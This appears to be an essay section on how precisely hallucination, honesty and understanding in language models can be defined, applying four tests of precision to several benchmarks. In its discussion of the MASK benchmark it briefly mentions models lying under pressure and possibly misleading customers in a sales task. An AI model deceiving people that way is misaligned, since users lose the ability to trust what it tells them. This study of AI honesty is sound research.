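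Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023) that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. People rely on concepts and causal models, which work well when information is scarce, while large models can draw on statistical patterns in far more text than anyone could read. Researchers can learn more by asking what each kind is good for than by asking whether models understand. But if they define the machine's kind of understanding as whatever the machine does, then it understands by definition, much as intelligence becomes whatever an intelligence test measures.

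### Four tests of precision

Shanahan and Cappelen could accept the same experimental results and still disagree about whether the model believes anything. Researchers who want to measure something therefore don't have to settle the philosophical question first. For their purposes, a definition can be precise in four ways:

1. It specifies a procedure that someone else could follow.
2. Different raters who apply it to the same answers agree.
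3. It agrees with other measures of the same thing.
4. It predicts something that wasn't used to define it.

A definition can do well on one of these and fail another. Müller and colleagues' System Hallucination Scale has an explicit procedure, in which users rate a chatbot on ten statements about matters such as accuracy and sources. In a study with 193 participants, the scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, which means that ratings on the ten statements tended to rise and fall together. But the participants wrote their own prompts, so the study doesn't show that two people would rate the same answer alike. Nobody checked the answers for accuracy either, so a persuasive falsehood could score well. Müller and colleagues say that the scale measures perceived reliability and that they haven't compared it with any objective measure of hallucination.

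The same tests apply to definitions of hallucination, honesty and understanding. Kim and colleagues, for example, define hallucination as a confident wrong answer. The MASK benchmark assesses honesty by comparing a model's statement under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. For understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues require that a model that can define a concept can also use it.

All three papers give a procedure, but each procedure depends on choices that a reader could miss. Kim and colleagues' labels depend on which rewordings and instructions the evaluator tries, and the paper describes the labels as diagnostics, not intrinsic properties of the model. MASK needs a rule for when a model asserts something, and Mancoridis and colleagues have to decide which uses of a concept to test.

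Kim and colleagues' kappa of about 0.8 measures how stable their labels are as paraphrases are added, not whether two raters would agree that a reply is correct or expresses uncertainty. The labels seem fairly stable. When the researchers varied the sampling settings, Llama's replies had identical wording only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators, who used a simpler definition of hallucination, agreed well. Agreement on honesty looks harder to reach, since judges disagree about when a model is asserting something. Beger and colleagues reduced the problem for understanding by using grid puzzles, where a program can check the answers, but that option isn't available for most concepts.

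**Other measures.** All three definitions do worse here. Existing hallucination detectors that rely on uncertainty gave their highest average score, 0.61, to questions that Kim and colleagues label "expressed uncertainty", which their definition doesn't count as hallucinations. Confabulations averaged 0.54 and semantic illusions 0.43. The scores varied a lot between detectors, so the order is uncertain, but the detectors clearly weren't built to pick out confident errors. MASK's labels could conflict with a probe's, as in the Volvo B58 example. Mancoridis and colleagues' two tests of incoherence gave very different impressions of o3-mini.

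McDermott's advice amounts to requiring that a measure predict something beyond itself. Otherwise its name tells us no more than an arbitrary label like G0034. Kim and colleagues' definition has the strongest case for meeting this requirement. It predicts that errors which disappear under some rewording of the question will be easier to correct, and existing methods did correct far more of them than of other errors. Those methods were given only the original question, and the gap also appeared with methods that don't use paraphrases, so the result doesn't simply follow from how the errors were labelled. Lucky guesses could still explain part of it.

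MASK has less support because its scores didn't significantly predict success at deception in a game. A better experiment could test whether models with low scores also mislead customers in a sales task.

Mancoridis and colleagues' definition predicts that models that can state a rule will often fail to apply it. Beger and colleagues found that this prediction held for newer models and a different kind of task, but their repeated-task comparison suggests that many of the errors may come from general unreliability.
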